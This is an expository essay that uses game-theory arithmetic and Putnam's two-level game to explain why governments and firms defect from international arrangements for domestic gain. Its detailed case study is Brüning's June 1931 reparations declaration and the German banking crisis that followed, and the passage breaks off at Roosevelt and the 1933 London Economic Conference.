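# Deliberate defection from shared international arrangements for domestic political gain

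## What defection for domestic gain means, and when it pays

In June 1931 the German chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, declared that Germany could no longer pay reparations for the First World War, and investors fled the German currency. Such acts puzzle historians and political scientists because a government damages an arrangement its own country relies on, apparently to please people at home. The same puzzle arises with debts, currency agreements, arms control, industry alliances and, since 2024, the safety pledges of companies that build AI. "Walking away from a deal" can mean several different things, so some definitions are needed first.

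### Terms

An international regime is a set of rules, formal or informal, by which states or firms in several countries limit what each may do. The standard academic definition, from Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), is wider and covers principles, norms, rules and procedures "around which actors' expectations converge". Under either definition, a regime does not need a treaty. The written plans for German reparations were a regime, and so is an understanding among companies in several countries not to sell a certain product until it passes a certain test.

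Defection means breaking, leaving or publicly repudiating a regime's obligations while the other members still keep them. President Jimmy Carter had the chance to defect after the Bonn summit of 1978, which Putnam (1988) reconstructs in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. At the summit, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and Carter promised to free American oil prices from government control by the end of 1980. The Germans and Japanese enacted their part more than six months before Carter acted on his. He would have defected if he had then kept the controls, but he lifted them.

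Exit is formal withdrawal under the regime's own rules. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, a draft paper on how domestic politics affects withdrawals, includes Brexit and Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission among its examples. Exit can be defection in spirit, as when a member leaves in order to do what the rules forbade, but a member that gives notice, settles its debts and goes on observing most of the rules has done something different.

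In a renegotiation, the members change their obligations by agreement. The economic historian Straumann (2020) counts almost 30 conferences that diplomats and politicians held on the reparations system. They agreed on the Dawes Plan in 1924 and the Young Plan in 1930.

The remaining case is a government that cannot comply. Its treasury may run out of foreign currency, or its leader may promise in good faith and then fail to win approval at home. Putnam calls the second involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused to approve the change.

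A defection for domestic gain may do little damage to the arrangement, and the arrangement may have been a bad one, so none of these labels implies that the defection was wrong. The leader's motive, the damage done and the merit of the arrangement are separate questions, and the answer to one is poor evidence about the other two.

### Four tests

Domestic gain is whatever the decision-maker wins at home by defecting, such as votes, a coalition's survival, official favour or market share. A defection should meet four conditions before anyone calls it deliberate and domestically motivated.

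1. The actor depended on the regime. A government that gets nothing from an arrangement gives up nothing by leaving it, and then there is no puzzle.
2. An option within the rules was open. In 1931, for instance, the Wanganui Chronicle's *German Crisis Over* (1931) mentioned an expected German request in August for the moratorium, or pause in payments, under the Young Plan. Where no such option exists, the act may be plain inability to comply.
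3. Somebody had warned the actor of the damage. Otherwise a miscalculation explains the act just as well.
4. Records from the time show a domestic motive: minutes, diaries or letters in which the decision-maker or close advisers weigh the votes or the coalition.

It is usually hard to tell from the records why a leader defected, because leaders have good reasons to misdescribe their motives in public. A negotiator may present a choice as a necessity, and Putnam concedes that neither the other side nor outside analysts can always tell the difference. He quotes a British diplomat who called complaining about domestic constraints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". In the 1954 talks over Trieste, a weak Italian government said it could lose the election unless it got something, and the British negotiator recalled that this argument nearly always worked. A leader's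 claims of domestic pressure are therefore weak evidence that the pressure left him no choice.

Leaders also feign reluctance to cooperate. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, posed as a reluctant party to the Bonn bargain until the end, but privately favoured the stimulus that foreigners were demanding. Only his closest advisers suspected this. A historian relying only on the press conferences would wrongly conclude that he was giving in to foreign pressure for a policy he opposed.

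Even good records may show mixed motives. Each leader at Bonn believed that the bargain served his nation and probably himself as well. The useful question is therefore whether a leader would have done the same with no election to win and no coalition partner to keep. Evidence can come from positions he held earlier, when they put him at a disadvantage, and from whether he lost interest in the grievance once he had won the vote.

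Defection out of sincere disagreement should be distinguished from defection for domestic gain. On Putnam's reading, perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, which Britain and France could also have accepted. Woodrow Wilson refused the reservations out of conviction. The treaty failed in the Senate, and his refusal ruined him politically. A government may likewise leave a regime because it thinks the rules are unjust or harmful. Treating every such departure as opportunism assumes that the regime was worth keeping, which is one of the things in dispute. The distinction also affects the remedy, because better rules may bring back a sincere critic but will do little about a leader who wants approval at home.

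Conviction and domestic calculation can also both influence a government's decision to leave. According to *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, disagreement with other members would by itself predict many more withdrawals than happen. The paper suggests that governments hold back when they expect opposition at home. That is plausible, but it shows only that leaving is less politically risky when opposition is weak. The claim that governments leave for domestic gain is stronger, because it requires that leaving improve their political position at home.

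### The leader at two tables

Putnam's two-level game is the usual starting point for explaining how such a gain arises. A leader sits at two tables, an international one with foreign counterparts and a domestic one with party figures, legislators, government agencies, interest groups and his own political advisers. Negotiators first reach a tentative international agreement (Level I), and then each side's constituents decide whether to accept it (Level II). Putnam calls this second step ratification, even if nobody votes. For example, trade unions that refuse to go along with an austerity programme agreed with the International Monetary Fund have, in effect, declined to ratify it. Constituents can only accept or reject the agreement, since any change reopens the international talks.

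A side's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would be approved at home. A deal is possible only where the sides' win-sets overlap. A small win-set makes agreement less likely and a leader more likely to fail to deliver, but it also strengthens his bargaining position, because he can say that he would never get a worse deal approved at home.

A defection can harm the country and still benefit its leader, because domestic groups respond much more to who gains and who loses than to the national total. Putnam's example is a trade deal that helps Silicon Valley and hurts the steel town of Aliquippa. A president who never expected the steelworkers' votes can easily sign a deal that a president who depends on them may be unable to sign. Leaders also have interests of their own. Putnam presumes that a leader who must choose will normally put domestic politics first, since his job often depends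 on it, and he remarks in a footnote that leaders can sometimes benefit at home "by loudly rejecting a proffered international deal". He does not develop the point, but it describes the defections discussed here rather well.

Domestic politics can also hold a leader to an international bargain. After Germany and Japan had enacted their measures, hardly anyone in Carter's administration, on either side of the argument over oil prices, dismissed the Bonn pledge as irrelevant, even though the temptation to renege should have been overpowering. Putnam attributes this to the serious political and diplomatic damage that reneging would have done.

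He describes the two tables as a metaphor, and it gives no method for weighing a leader's gain this year against losses in later years. The standard tool for that is the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### The arithmetic of one defection

Two members of a regime choose each year whether to keep the rules (cooperate) or break them (defect). Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, defecting is better whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two members who meet only once will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

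Repetition changes the result. Players who do not know when the game will end can answer each other's moves, and Axelrod (2000) describes this "shadow of the future" as the basis for cooperation even among egoists. Let w be the weight on the future: how much a decision-maker values next year's outcome relative to this year's, from 0 to 1. Assume that one defection ends cooperation for good. The defector gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). That stream of losses is worth 2w/(1 − w) today, and cooperation holds when it is at least as large as the gain of 2, which works out as

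w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Now add an election. Breaking the rules this year, and only this year, brings the leader a further 4 at home. Defecting alone is then worth 9, and the condition becomes

w ≥ (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75.

A leader's weight on the future, w, depends on his patience and his hold on office. For example, a leader might value next year in office at 95 percent of this year, have a 70 percent chance each year of staying in power, and place no value on years out of office. His w is then 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, which is between 0.5 and 0.75. In an ordinary year, keeping the rules is worth about 9 to him in total and breaking them about 7, so he keeps them. In the year of the prize, breaking them is worth about 11, so he breaks them.

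| Yearly chance of staying in office | Weight on the future | Ordinary year | Year with a domestic prize of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.475 | defects | defects |
| 70% | 0.665 | cooperates | defects |
| 80% | 0.76 | cooperates | cooperates |

In the middle row, the same person is a reliable member for years and then breaks the regime, although his partners, his character and his view of the rules have not changed. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of what he will do when defection offers him a domestic political gain.

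His partners can work this out too. Suppose a foreign leader gives the future a weight of 0.6. He will cooperate with a member who always cooperates. But if the prize may turn up in any year, and he cannot predict which, he does better to defect first once the yearly chance of it exceeds about 11 percent. The regime can then fail before anyone has collected a domestic prize.

Better monitoring helps less than one might expect, because someone who defects for applause wants everybody to notice. In *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, Harstad (2024) assumes that defections sometimes go unnoticed and calculates how likely detection must be for members to comply. In a simple version of his model, the probability must be at least 1/w − 1, and the payoffs used here give the same formula. For the leader with w = 0.665, that is about 50 percent, which inspectors might well achieve. With the prize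 of 4, the required figure is three times as high, about 150 percent, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent.

### Where the numbers are fragile

The example assumes that the leader cares nothing for what happens after he leaves office, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If he values a year out of office at just 6 percent of a year in it, because his party or his country will still be living with the consequences, he turns the prize down. This makes it hard to explain defection by short terms of office alone, since complete indifference must be rare.

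The 6 percent figure assumes that the regime would otherwise last forever. If the regime has a one-in-five chance each year of collapsing for some other reason, the leader will decline to defect only if he values years out of office at least about 92 percent as much as years in it. His beliefs about the regime's prospects may therefore matter as much as his ambition. A leader who thinks the regime is doomed sees little to lose in breaking it, and an honest critic can hold that belief as easily as an opportunist.

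The example also assumes a fixed chance of staying in office, but in reality voters respond to what leaders do. Conconi and Sahuguet, in *Policymakers' Horizon and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, model two countries in a prisoner's dilemma and find that the wish for re-election can discipline leaders. Cooperation is easier to sustain between leaders with limited but renewable terms than between leaders who stay forever, the opposite of what the table above suggests. Much depends on when voters feel the consequences. In Harstad's summary of their work, an incumbent may want to defect in an election year because voters won't feel them until after the election. Spycher (2024), in *Elections and Political Polarisation*, points to a related mismatch in environmental agreements between short election cycles and long treaty commitments.

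Domestic politics also affects which treaties leaders sign. *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, by Harstad and Kessler, models politicians who want restraint in future but are tempted to abandon it while they are in office themselves. A treaty lets them bind their successors, and in this model more countries sign when politics is unstable and polarised. Leaders can also have incentives to sign treaties that are likely to be broken. Harstad describes an incumbent who signs a deliberately weak treaty, with penalties just strong enough that his own party would comply and the opposition would not. If the median voter wants compliance, that voter has a reason to re-elect him. Penalties strong enough to bind both parties would remove this advantage. Conversely, an incumbent who dislikes the obligations can gain an electoral advantage by signing a treaty that he and the median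 voter will later prefer to break. In both cases the incumbent deliberately leaves room for defection, and its timing depends on who wins the election.

Retaliation may also be milder than the example assumes. Under tit for tat, which Axelrod uses to illustrate reciprocity, a player cooperates first and then copies the other's previous move. Against this strategy, a leader can defect once, receive 0 the next year, and return to 3 the year after. Defecting in an ordinary year gains him 2 and then loses him 3, so cooperation requires a w of at least two-thirds, and the leader whose w is 0.665 falls just short. With the prize, he gains 6 and loses at most 3, so defection leaves any leader better off, however patient he is.

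Permanent retaliation deters better, but it destroys the regime over a single lapse, even one the negotiators did not choose, such as Congress's refusal to abolish the American Selling Price. Escape clauses, which let a member temporarily suspend an obligation if it accepts a penalty, are one attempt to avoid this dilemma.

Finally, leaders act on the payoffs they expect. If a breakdown will bring −3 a year instead of the expected 1, the threshold in the year of the prize falls to (9 − 3)/(9 + 3) = 0.5, and the leader at 0.665 should have kept the rules. Mistakes of that size are plausible. Putnam reports that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries, even though they were allies preparing carefully for a summit. Immediate costs, such as a run on the currency, reduce the prize directly and would deter even an impatient leader who saw them coming.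 A warning belongs among the four tests because it separates a leader who took the risk knowingly from one who was unaware of it.

### Firms

A company fits the same model with a few substitutions. Putnam framed his account for negotiators representing any two organisations, including labour and management. Sahuguet and Conconi's *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* describes the players as long-lived organisations run by people with shorter tenures. They had countries in mind, but a corporation and its chief executive also match the description. The board, the shareholders, the large customers and the home government sit at the executive's domestic table. The gain from defecting may be a public contract, relief from an investigation or a rival's customers.

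Suppose companies in several countries have agreed to hold back a product until it passes joint tests, and one government offers its national firm a contract worth 4 to drop out. The firm's chief executive has a patience of 0.95 and an 85 percent chance each year of keeping the job, so w, the product of the two, is about 0.81. The firm stays in because w is above the threshold of 0.75.

But in a market, unlike in the game, the firm that defects first may keep some of the customers it wins, even after the others follow. If that raises its yearly payoff after the breakdown from 1 to 2, the threshold becomes (9 − 3)/(9 − 2), or about 0.86, and the same executive now defects. Such lasting advantages make restraint among competitors harder to sustain than in the basic game.

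The four tests also apply to firms, though the evidence is thinner. Governments eventually open their archives, but companies seldom publish board minutes unless a court or legislature compels them. Researchers therefore have little evidence of the motive for a recent corporate defection beyond its timing and the firm's public statements.

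## Germany, 1931: the chancellor's declaration against reparations

For the German declaration of June 1931, by contrast, historians can read the cabinet's minutes and the monthly balance sheets of the big Berlin banks, but they still disagree about how much of the disaster that followed was the chancellor's doing.

### Reparations, gold and foreign credit

In 1921 the Allies set Germany's reparations at 132 billion gold marks. Ritschl (2012), in *Reparations, Deficits, and Debt Default*, treats 82 billion of this as mostly a bargaining chip that the British and French governments needed for domestic purposes. The other 50 billion was a real demand, about equal to Germany's output in 1913.

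The order in which Germany had to pay its creditors matters more here than the total it owed. Under the Dawes Plan of 1924, foreigners who lent to German firms and cities had first call on Germany's foreign currency, ahead of the governments collecting reparations. Lending to Germany therefore looked safe, and in most years Germany borrowed more than it paid in reparations. The Young Plan of 1930 removed most of this protection. Commercial lenders kept their priority for at most a year, after which reparations ranked first. By the spring of 1931, on Ritschl's figures, Germany's foreign debt was approaching 100 percent of its annual output. Anything a German chancellor said about reparations now also mattered to private lenders, because Germany might have nothing left for them after paying the Allies, or might stop paying the Allies and then stop paying them too.

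Germany was also on the gold standard. Its central bank, the Reichsbank, exchanged marks for gold or foreign currency at a fixed rate, and had to hold gold and foreign currency worth at least 40 percent of its banknotes. Commercial banks kept little cash because they could normally sell bills of exchange (short-term promises to pay) to the Reichsbank when they needed money. In a run on the mark, the Reichsbank's job of supplying banks with cash would conflict with its job of maintaining the fixed rate. Depositors would withdraw marks and exchange them for dollars or gold, shrinking its reserves, and every mark it then issued to help a bank would bring it closer to the legal minimum.

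### A chancellor without a majority

Brüning, of the Catholic Centre Party, became chancellor in March 1930, just after President Paul von Hindenburg dismissed a government led by the Social Democrats. Hindenburg promised Brüning the use of his emergency power to make law by decree, which he had refused the previous government. According to *Made in Germany* (Ferguson and Temin, 2001), Hindenburg and his advisers wanted a more authoritarian government, allied with the right, that would quickly shake off reparations and the limits that the Treaty of Versailles placed on German power. Brüning needed the president's signature on every decree and enough support in parliament, the Reichstag, to prevent a majority from annulling it.

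In July 1930 the Reichstag annulled Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget decree by 236 votes to 221, according to a chronology by the historical association Weimarer Republik e.V., and President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag. In the September election the Nazis became the second-largest party, and the parties behind the government won only about a third of the seats. Investors withdrew 800 million Reichsmarks from the country in a month.

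Brüning won some of them back with austerity. He raised taxes, cut spending and officials' pay, and borrowed $125 million through a syndicate led by the American bank Lee, Higginson. The Social Democrats disliked all this but feared what would follow if he fell, so they "tolerated" his government. When they wavered, he threatened to pull his party out of the coalition in Prussia, where the Social Democrats controlled the police.

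He also reassured the creditors. In October 1930 he told an interviewer that his government did not intend to seek a moratorium, though he could not predict what would happen if the slump continued and his financial plan failed (*War Reparations*, Waikato Times, June 1931). In speeches early in 1931 he warned Germans that repudiating reparations or other debts would be ruinous.

### How the French loan market opened and closed

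For a few months this worked. The Reichsbank's reserves rose slowly between January and April 1931. The bonds that Germany had sold abroad under the Young Plan rose from 70.5 at the end of December to 80.6 by the end of April. In February the government raised another short-term credit abroad, and the Banque de Paris et des Pays-Bas, a large Paris bank, took part at the French government's request. France held just over a fifth of the world's gold and was the only country in Europe that could realistically have made the long-term loan Brüning wanted. Its foreign minister, Aristide Briand, hoped that easing Germany's finances would keep a more nationalist government out of power there, and he attached no political conditions to the credit.

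Ferguson and Temin put great weight on this episode, which they think historians had forgotten. Much of their evidence for the optimism is newspaper reporting of what bankers thought, and observers at the time argued over how much of the economic improvement was seasonal. One short-term credit was also much less than a long-term loan big enough to refinance the German state. But French banks had refused any part in the Lee, Higginson loan a few months earlier, so French policy had certainly changed.

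On 21 March Germany and Austria announced a plan for a customs union. A secret committee convened by the German Foreign Office had prepared it, and most of the cabinet learned of it at the last minute. Brüning told his ministers that the timing was unfortunate. The peace treaties forbade the two countries to unite, and the French saw the customs union as a first step towards doing so. The New York Times ran the headline "Paris loan market shut by Reich move." French politicians who had backed Briand withdrew their support, and in May he narrowly lost the French presidential election.

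The Young bonds, however, rose from 78.8 at the end of February to 80.0 at the end of March and 80.6 at the end of April. Investors who already held German debt seem to have taken the customs union calmly, and the damage came through French politics, which closed off new long-term money.

The government needed that money. Germany's total public debt had risen from 14.6 billion Reichsmarks in March 1928 to 24.0 billion in March 1931. The finance minister, Hermann Dietrich, told Brüning in April that balancing the year's budget would take another 440 million in cuts. When the government asked one bank for a longer-term loan, the bank replied that further lending would have to wait for a new reparations settlement, because until then recent lenders might be repaid only after the holders of reparations bonds. In early May even a domestic bond issue for the post office failed.

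### Why Brüning spoke in June

In the first half of May, Brüning was still inclined to leave reparations alone until after the French and American elections of 1932. His advisers disagreed about the risk. Hans Luther, the president of the Reichsbank, opposed any move, warning that Germany might one day be unable to obtain the foreign currency it needed. Dietrich thought lenders were unlikely to withdraw short-term credits, but he was thinking of a postponement under the Young Plan, and not before 1932.

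By the end of the month Brüning had decided to act at once. He was preparing another decree of pay cuts and tax rises, and he believed that he could not impose it, or hold out against the Nationalists and the Nazis, without also offering Germans an attack on reparations. He had not found a promising tactic abroad or concluded that the creditors were ready. Ferguson and Temin add that he would need votes from the right when the decree came before the Reichstag, and that the defence minister, General Wilhelm Groener, who had influence with Hindenburg, advised him not to wait. Luther and others again warned that the plan could destroy Germany's credit. Some of them proposed a smaller package of cuts and an all-out effort to find an international loan.

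Brüning had been invited to meet British ministers at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, and timed the decree to appear as he arrived in England. Hindenburg signed it on 5 June. The decree, set out at length in Der Volksfreund's *Notverordnung* (1931), closed a gap of 574 million Reichsmarks in the central budget with 306 million in cuts and 268 million in extra revenue. Officials lost between 4 and 8 percent of their pay, on top of a 6 percent cut in January. Married women and people under 21 could now draw unemployment benefit only if they had no other support.

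The government published a declaration with it. The declaration, written in German, said that "the limit of the privations we can impose on our people has been reached" and that Germany's finances made relief from "unbearable" reparations imperative. It gave no date for stopping payment and did not even ask for the postponement that the Young Plan allowed. Brüning told reporters at Southampton, "We have no definite programme," according to the press report *German Effort*. Germany neither missed a payment nor gave notice. If the declaration was a defection, it consisted only of repudiating reparations in public.

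The ambiguity was useful to Brüning because Germans could read the text as the start of a campaign against reparations, while foreign governments could read it as a report on German finances. The text did not reassure lenders. The government issued it with an official denial that Germany would soon have to suspend payments on reparations and private debts, and Ferguson and Temin think the denial itself alarmed lenders.

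At home the declaration was far more popular than the decree. The Social Democratic newspaper Der Volksfreund attacked the decree's cuts as antisocial and complained that the new crisis tax took two or three times as much from wage earners as from people with other income. But it agreed with the main points of what the government had told the creditors.

### The run, the calm and the collapse

Around 25 May, German newspapers began to speculate about a request for relief, and the run began. In the first six days of June the Reichsbank paid out 164 million Reichsmarks in gold and foreign currency, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *June 1931*. On 13 June it raised its discount rate, the rate at which it lent to banks, from 5 to 7 percent. The Young bonds traded at 63 that day. The Reichsbank's reserves still covered more than 60 percent of its notes at the end of May, but by early July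 they had fallen below the legal minimum of 40 percent.

Meanwhile Brüning nearly lost his decree. The Social Democrats and the parties of the right both denounced the cuts. The People's Party, which was close to big business, demanded that the Reichstag meet to revise or annul them, and *The German Budget*, a press report from Berlin, predicted that the government would resign if the Reichstag met. Brüning offered small concessions and again threatened the coalition in Prussia. On 16 June the Social Democrats gave way, and the decree survived. The next day the Berlin stock exchange was firmer, according to the *Wanganui Chronicle*, and withdrawals stopped.

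The calm lasted only a few days. The run resumed after reports spread of huge losses at Nordwolle, a wool company whose main lender was the Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank.

On 8 June the American government's official position was still that reparations were mainly a European problem and that it would wait and see, according to the Taranaki Daily News's *Germans' Plea* (1931). On 20 June President Herbert Hoover proposed that all governments suspend payments on reparations and war debts for a year. He acted in haste. *The Ambassador in Germany (Sackett) to the Secretary of State* (1931) reports that the ambassador was waiting that night for the final text of a message the American government wanted from the Germans, who had drafted it under pressure because Hindenburg was away in East Prussia. Hoover wanted to prevent a German collapse that would have hurt American investors and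 the American state. His proposal freed Germany from paying 1,697.3 million gold marks for the year from July 1931, a sum reported three days later in the German newspaper article *Verzichtet auf eine Milliarde* (1931).

The Young bonds recovered to 75 by the end of June, but France held out until 6 July and withdrawals continued. The Danatbank collapsed on 13 July. The government guaranteed its deposits and closed all banks for the next two days, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *July 1931*. A memorandum in U.S. State Department files notes that the Reichsbank no longer had enough money to buy the sound bills other banks offered it. Hoover did not want a public loan to Germany. France would lend only on political conditions, which people in England condemned as sharply as the Germans did, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Financial Aid for Germany* (1931). Meetings of ministers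 in Paris and London in July produced no new money.

In July and August the government restricted dealings in foreign currency and froze foreigners' short-term credits. Germany kept its official gold parity, but marks and gold no longer moved freely. Brüning could now have spent more without fear of losing gold, but he continued to cut spending.

### A currency crisis or a banking crisis?

If the banks were about to fail anyway, the declaration did much less harm than the sequence of events suggests. Ferguson and Temin argue that the banks were victims. They collected the following figures, with deposits in millions of Reichsmarks. Sight deposits could be withdrawn within a week, and time deposits within three months.

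| End of month, 1931 | Young bonds | Sight deposits, six big Berlin banks | Time deposits, six big Berlin banks | Time deposits, other credit banks | Savings banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80.0 | 3,819 | 4,666 | 1,002 | 11,064 |
| April | 80.6 | 3,657 | 4,801 | 1,049 | 11,165 |
| May | 70.0 | 3,626 | 4,632 | 979 | 11,225 |
| June | 75.0 | 3,626 | 3,519 | 913 | 11,074 |
| July | – | 3,891 | 2,370 | 782 | – |

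German deposits hardly moved in May, although the largest Austrian bank, the Creditanstalt, collapsed in the middle of that month and many historians think the panic spread from there. When German deposits fell in June, the pattern did not fit an ordinary bank panic, in which people first withdraw the money they can get at fastest. Sight deposits did not fall at all, while time deposits at the big Berlin banks fell by 24 percent. Those banks held most of the foreigners' money. By the end of June, their foreign deposits were 75 percent of their March level and their domestic deposits were 99 percent. Banks in a panic also call in loans to rebuild their cash, but the big banks' short-term loans shrank by only about 1 percent.

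The bonds fell by about an eighth in May, before the declaration. In Paris, where daily prices survive, the sharp drop came in the week of 27 May, just after the first newspaper speculation. This timing fits the view that talk of reparations started the run. But German shares had been falling since April, and the post office loan had failed early in May, so investors were already worried about the budget.

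In a 2004 article, Isabel Schnabel called the events a "twin crisis", in which political shocks drove money out of the mark and the banks had taken risks that left them unable to cope. Ferguson and Temin (2004) objected in the same journal, in *Comment on "The German Twin Crisis of 1931"*, that this was the familiar argument about bad banks and that the crisis had clearly begun with the currency. Schnabel answered in *Reply to Thomas Ferguson and Peter Temin's "Comment on 'The German Twin Crisis of 1931'"* (2004) that she had never claimed it was purely a banking crisis. She argued that the banks' weaknesses interacted with the currency problems. The two sides therefore disagree less about how the run began than about why it ended with the banks closed.

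Deposit figures for individual banks suggest that a run on the currency in June became a run on weak banks in July. In June the Danatbank lost 33 percent of its time deposits, but the state-owned Reichs-Kredit-Gesellschaft lost 38 percent. Depositors had little reason to fear that a state-owned bank would fail, so they were probably moving their money out of marks. By the end of July, the Danatbank had lost 70 percent of its time deposits since March and the other large private banks about 44 percent each, while the state-owned bank had lost only 9 percent and was gaining deposits again. Depositors were apparently now choosing between banks, though the July figures need some caution because the government was restricting withdrawals.

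The brief calm in the middle of June is harder to interpret. Ferguson and Temin attribute it to the survival of the budget decree, while other economic historians attribute it to the Bank of England's agreement, on the same day, to lend to Austria's central bank. Ferguson and Temin reply that a loan to Austria would hardly have stopped Germans from emptying their local banks. That is a fair objection, but savings deposits fell by only 1.3 percent in June, so there was not much of a local drain to stop. The run then resumed on news about a wool company, even though the budget was safe and the Austrian loan was in place. Neither explanation easily accounts for this. The Danatbank's bad lending clearly mattered by then, although the Reichsbank could probably have rescued the bank if it had still had its May reserves.

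*Currency versus banking in the financial crisis of 1931* (Ritschl and Sarferaz, 2014) estimated separate monetary and financial influences for Germany and the United States. It found that the crisis spread substantially from Germany to America through the financial system, with little spread the other way. This counts against the claim, common in Germany at the time, that American withdrawals had caused the crisis. It does not show whether the currency crisis or the banking crisis came first inside Germany.

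Ritschl himself attributes the crisis mainly to foreign debt. Once that debt approached the limit of what Germany could be expected to repay, lenders would have stopped lending sooner or later, whatever the chancellor said. On this view, the declaration mattered because it reopened the question of who would be paid first, and it may have determined only when the crisis came.

### How much choice did he have?

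In 1979 the economic historian Knut Borchardt argued that Brüning could not have borrowed his way out of the slump, because nobody would lend. Carl-Ludwig Holtfrerich and others disputed this, and German historians have argued over it bitterly since. Ritschl largely sides with Borchardt. He notes that the German government placed no bond issues between early 1929 and mid-1934 except the internationally guaranteed Young loan. He goes too far in writing that it got no foreign credit after the September 1930 election, since it borrowed abroad that autumn and the following February.

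Ferguson and Temin ask whether Brüning also had "no choice" about the customs union. Germany had a prospect of French money until he approved it. Borchardt could be right that Brüning had no choice in June but wrong about March, because by June the government had helped to eliminate its own alternatives.

A shortage of credit may explain the cuts but not the declaration. Brüning could have published the decree without mentioning reparations, but he thought that doing so would bring down his government. Whether he was right depends on German politics and cannot be determined from foreign debt figures.

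Of the four tests for a deliberate, domestically motivated defection, dependence is the easiest to establish in Germany's case. Germany relied on foreign credit, and its standing with lenders rested on its promise to pay.

Under the Young Plan, Germany could also have postponed part of its payments for up to two years without breaking the rules. This was a poor option, because a formal request might have started the same run. John Maynard Keynes had predicted in 1929 that even an expected moratorium "would so damage Germany's credit that a crisis would be precipitated by the announcement". Keeping quiet about reparations, or trying the smaller package, would have carried less risk abroad.

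Luther had warned Brüning twice, and Brüning had used much the same warning himself a few months before. But his finance minister thought the danger small, so Brüning could tell himself that the experts were divided. He knew he was taking a risk, but may have underestimated it.

The evidence of a domestic motive is strong, but it explains the timing of the declaration better than its aim. Almost every German politician thought reparations unjust, and Brüning had wanted to end them since he took office. He had planned to keep paying and cutting spending until the creditors saw that relief was in their interest. He was still pressing for an end to reparations when he fell from power a year later. The clearest sign of a domestic motive is that in early May he thought it best to wait until after November 1932 before raising the issue, but by the end of the month he was unwilling to wait. If he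 had not needed to win support for a decree and placate the right wing, he would probably have raised the same demand later and more quietly.

### Who gained

The parties of the right attacked Brüning's decree despite the declaration, and the votes that saved him on 16 June came from the Social Democrats, whom he had threatened. At most he gained another year of support from Hindenburg and the army.

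Germany got relief from reparations, and the declaration probably hastened it. Washington went from waiting to proposing a moratorium in twelve days, and the main event in those days was the run. At the end of 1931 an international committee reported that, given the slump, Germany should not resume payments under the Young Plan. At Lausanne in July 1932 the creditors agreed to cancel reparations in return for a final payment of 3 billion marks, which Germany never made. Hindenburg had dismissed Brüning at the end of May, so the new chancellor, Franz von Papen, signed the agreement.

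Germany paid 990 million Reichsmarks in reparations in 1931, about 700 million less than in 1930. In the same year its capital account went from a net inflow of 483 million to a net outflow of 2,677 million, a change of almost 3.2 billion. The declaration did not cause all of that change, but the flight of capital cost Germany several times what it saved on reparations that year.

Ferguson and Temin think much of the harm was avoidable. In their view, Brüning broke his international obligations three times in 1931, with the customs union, the declaration and the currency controls, and the banks would have survived if he had done so in almost any other order. For instance, if he had restricted dealings in the mark first, investors could not have rushed to exchange their marks for gold. This is hard to test, and controls imposed in April would have trapped the money of foreign lenders he was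 still courting. But they are right that Brüning blundered by frightening the lenders while they were still free to withdraw their money.

The crisis also hurt other countries. Hungary and Romania had severe bank runs in July, and the pressure then moved to Britain, which left the gold standard in September. Brüning had attacked the Young Plan and meant to stay on the gold standard, but the crisis damaged the gold standard at least as much as the Plan. Governments were still trying to repair the damage when they met in London in 1933.

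Ritschl reports a broad consensus among economic historians that Germany could have borne the reparations burden set in 1924. He calculates that paying reparations and closing the state's own deficits would together have cost 4 to 5 percent of output a year. By the end of 1931, however, output had collapsed, and an international committee advised against resuming payments. The creditors had good reason to end the Young Plan by then, but they could have ended it without a run on the mark.

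In Germany the slump continued until August 1932. The government had to recapitalise and take control of four of the five largest banks. The Nazi share of the vote rose from about 18 percent in September 1930 to about 37 percent in July 1932. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler, Peydró and colleagues, 2022) compared towns by their exposure to the Danatbank and found that the Nazi vote grew more in towns hit harder by the bank's failure, especially those with a history of anti-Semitism. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner, McKee and colleagues, 2021) studied about a thousand districts and a hundred cities over four elections between 1930 and 1933, and found that areas that suffered more from spending cuts and tax rises gave the Nazis a higher share of the vote.

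Both studies compare one place with another, so they do not show how many votes the Nazis would have won nationally without the bank failures or the cuts. The party's first large gain also came nine months before the declaration. Still, Brüning had attacked reparations partly to relieve pressure from the nationalist right, and the collapse that followed helped the Nazis, the most extreme party on that side.

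## The United States, 1933: Roosevelt rejects a currency agreement

The London Economic Conference met from 12 June to 27 July 1933 to revive trade and stabilize currencies after the crisis of 1931. By then little of the gold standard remained. *Sterling and Gold Divide the World* lists 35 countries that left it between April 1929 and April 1933. The United States held more gold than any other country, but in April, six weeks after taking office, President Franklin Roosevelt stopped gold exports and let the dollar fall.

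France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Italy and Poland were still on the gold standard. Each fall in the dollar or the pound made their exports more expensive and encouraged speculators to bet that their currencies would fall next. These countries wanted the United States and Britain to steady their exchange rates before anyone discussed tariffs. Roosevelt had encouraged them in a message of 16 May (reproduced in the online archive ibiblio), which called on the conference to end the "present chaos by a stabilization of currencies".

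### What the negotiators proposed

The Office of the Historian's *List of Papers*, the State Department's index of its conference telegrams, records the talks. On 16 June American, British and French negotiators sent home a plan for their central banks to prevent wide swings between the three currencies during the conference. Roosevelt rejected it the next day. The Americans in London replied that other governments would conclude either that the United States had reversed its plans or that its delegates had no authority. On 19 June Roosevelt repeated his reluctance, but asked whether an offer to keep the pound from rising above $4.25 during the conference would help.

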